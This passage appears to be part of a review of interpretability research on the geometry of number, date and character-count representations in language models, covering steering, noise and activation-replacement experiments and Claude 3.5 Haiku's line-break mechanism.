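Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, used the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparison and arithmetic. In BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, cosine similarity fell as the difference or the ratio between two numbers grew. Numbers this small can't settle whether a linear or logarithmic scale fits better, because over this range numbers and their logarithms have a correlation above 0.95, so both scales predict almost the same pattern. Unlike a linear scale, a logarithmic scale predicts that 8 and 9 are more alike than 1 and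 2. BERT followed this prediction in all the tasks they plotted, but Qwen2.5-Math did so only in some.

Hu and colleagues also report that the direction separating odd from even numbers is at 88.8 degrees to the direction of increasing size. An angle near 90 degrees is likely with these numbers, because the odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5. The primes in this range average 4.25, whereas the composites average 6.75, and the direction separating them is at 68.8 degrees to the direction of increasing size.

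### Steering with points sampled from a shape

A shape that fits the distances may still be a poor guide to changing what a model writes. The September 2026 benchmark *MAxBench* compares ten methods on four models and six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each method, the benchmark draws random points from the recovered shape and blends them into the model's activations while the model answers requests unrelated to the concept. Another model judges whether the answers mention the concept, cover a variety of examples, read fluently and follow the request. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

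With Gemma 3 1B, two methods that recover a single direction scored 0.68 and 1.04. Flat subspaces through the concept's average activation scored 1.54 to 1.59. Random points scattered around that average in every direction still scored 1.39, so a large part of the gain came from centering on the average. The scattered points did much worse in the three larger models, where the choice of directions mattered more.

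The developers tested a closed curve only for the days of the week:

| Score for days | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed curve through all the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Closed curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Asking the model to mention a day | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve scored clearly higher than the flat subspaces in one model, about the same in another and lower in the third. This is only weak evidence against the ring, because the score goes up when a model mentions all seven days but doesn't depend on whether it mentions them in order as the point moves around the curve.

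### Noise and pushes

Tiblias and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.2 3B needs the dimensions their method found. In the first layer, they added noise within those dimensions at the last token of each date. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when they disturbed only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

The experiment shows that the model relies on some information in the fitted plane, but it doesn't show that the circle matters. Noise would make the dates just as hard to tell apart if they lay in the same plane in a scrambled order.

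Tiblias and colleagues also found that better-fitting shapes tended to go with higher accuracy in the three instruction-tuned Llama models (rank correlation 0.51), but not in their three main models (−0.03). The correlation in the Llama models may come from differences between the tasks, because questions with only a few categories were among the easiest for Llama and also produced the highest fit scores.

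In Cacioli's study of numbers, the models were easiest to influence at layers where the geometry was less clear. He pushed activations along the direction of increasing size while the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama 3 8B, this changed the probability of the answer about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The two ratios were closer in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3.

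The direction came from the regression that fitted all 26 numbers perfectly, so many other directions would have fitted just as well. The later layers might also use size in a way that a push along one straight line cannot affect. The model may therefore still use the late geometry, but a good fit in a late layer isn't evidence that the model uses it to compare numbers.

Both models also had logarithmic patterns for durations and lengths, yet did no better than chance when comparing them. The questions mixed units, such as days with years, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than comparing sizes.

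### Steering along the curve and back

To test the order of a shape, researchers have to move the activation along it. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for every pair of weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 steps per path and 16 prompts. At each step, they compared the model's answer probabilities p with the nearest point q on a curve fitted through its normal answers, using the distance

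−log Σ √(pₖqₖ)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Adding it up along the path gives the departure from normal answers in the table below.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path through the normal answers, such as a gradual change from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the curve they had fitted to the activations, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

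| Concept | Departure along the curve | Departure along a straight line | Match of the optimised path with the curve | Match of a straight line with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The experiments rule out a straight line as the natural route between two distant values. This is a weak test of the smooth curve, because the curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line misses both. A route made of straight segments from each day to the next might do as well as the curve, and comparing the two would show whether the curvature between days matters.

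The reverse experiment is harder to dismiss because the search was optimized only for the answers. But many different activations can produce the same answers, so the path found also depends on where the search starts and which dimensions it can use. Wurgaft and colleagues restricted the search to 32 dimensions of the subspace in which they had fitted the curve.

They made these changes in layer 28 of 32, close to the output. The results therefore show that the ring influences which day the model names, but not that the model used it to work out the day. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model counted months by base-ten addition instead.

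Another experiment used a shape that the model could not have learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk across it. They then fitted a surface to the activations. MDS of distances along this surface produced a clean grid, while MDS of the straight-line distances produced a warped one. However, they supplied each word's position when they fitted the surface, which favours a clean grid. Moving the activation along one axis of the surface changed the row of the predicted word but hardly affected its column.

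### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of a model using a curved representation. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The decision depends on the number of characters in the current line, but the model receives tokens rather than characters.

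A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the counts do not lie along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve. The first six principal components accounted for 95% of its variance. As the gap between two counts grew, the cosine between their averages fell below zero and then rose above it again, as expected when a representation keeps only a few sinusoidal components.

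The bends have a use. An attention head, a part of the model that compares tokens and copies information between them, can multiply vectors by a fixed table and take their dot product. As a simplified example, suppose that the character count c and the line width w are angles on the same circle. If the head rotates the count by a fixed angle ε, the dot product becomes

cos(w − c − ε)

This is largest when the space left on the line, w − c, equals ε, so the head responds most strongly at that distance from the edge. If c and w were positions on a straight line, their product would keep growing as they increased, with no peak near the edge.

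Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the two curves in this way. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a fine estimate of the space left on the line. Near the end of the model, that estimate and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random case that needed a line break above one that didn't 91% of the time.

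In one of three checks on this account, deleting the dimensions that hold the character count substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The model therefore doesn't rely on those dimensions equally for every kind of prediction.

Next, in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only six dimensions. Position on the curve therefore affects the answer, which adding noise could not show. The 150 counts also lie close together, so the result doesn't depend on guesses about large gaps like those between weekdays.

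The last check used the account to predict a mistake the model would make. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where the count of characters may need to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the same heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and the few that lowered it sharply were mostly symbols used in code. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

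The replacement experiment does not show whether the averages also carried other information that changes with the count, such as the number of tokens in the line. The researchers chose a skill that even very small models learn, so the geometry may be unusually clean. They first tried to find the mechanism with probes and replacements alone, but made little progress because they were looking for a single number that combined the position in the line with its width. Features that a sparse dictionary method found without labels showed them that the model represents those two quantities separately.
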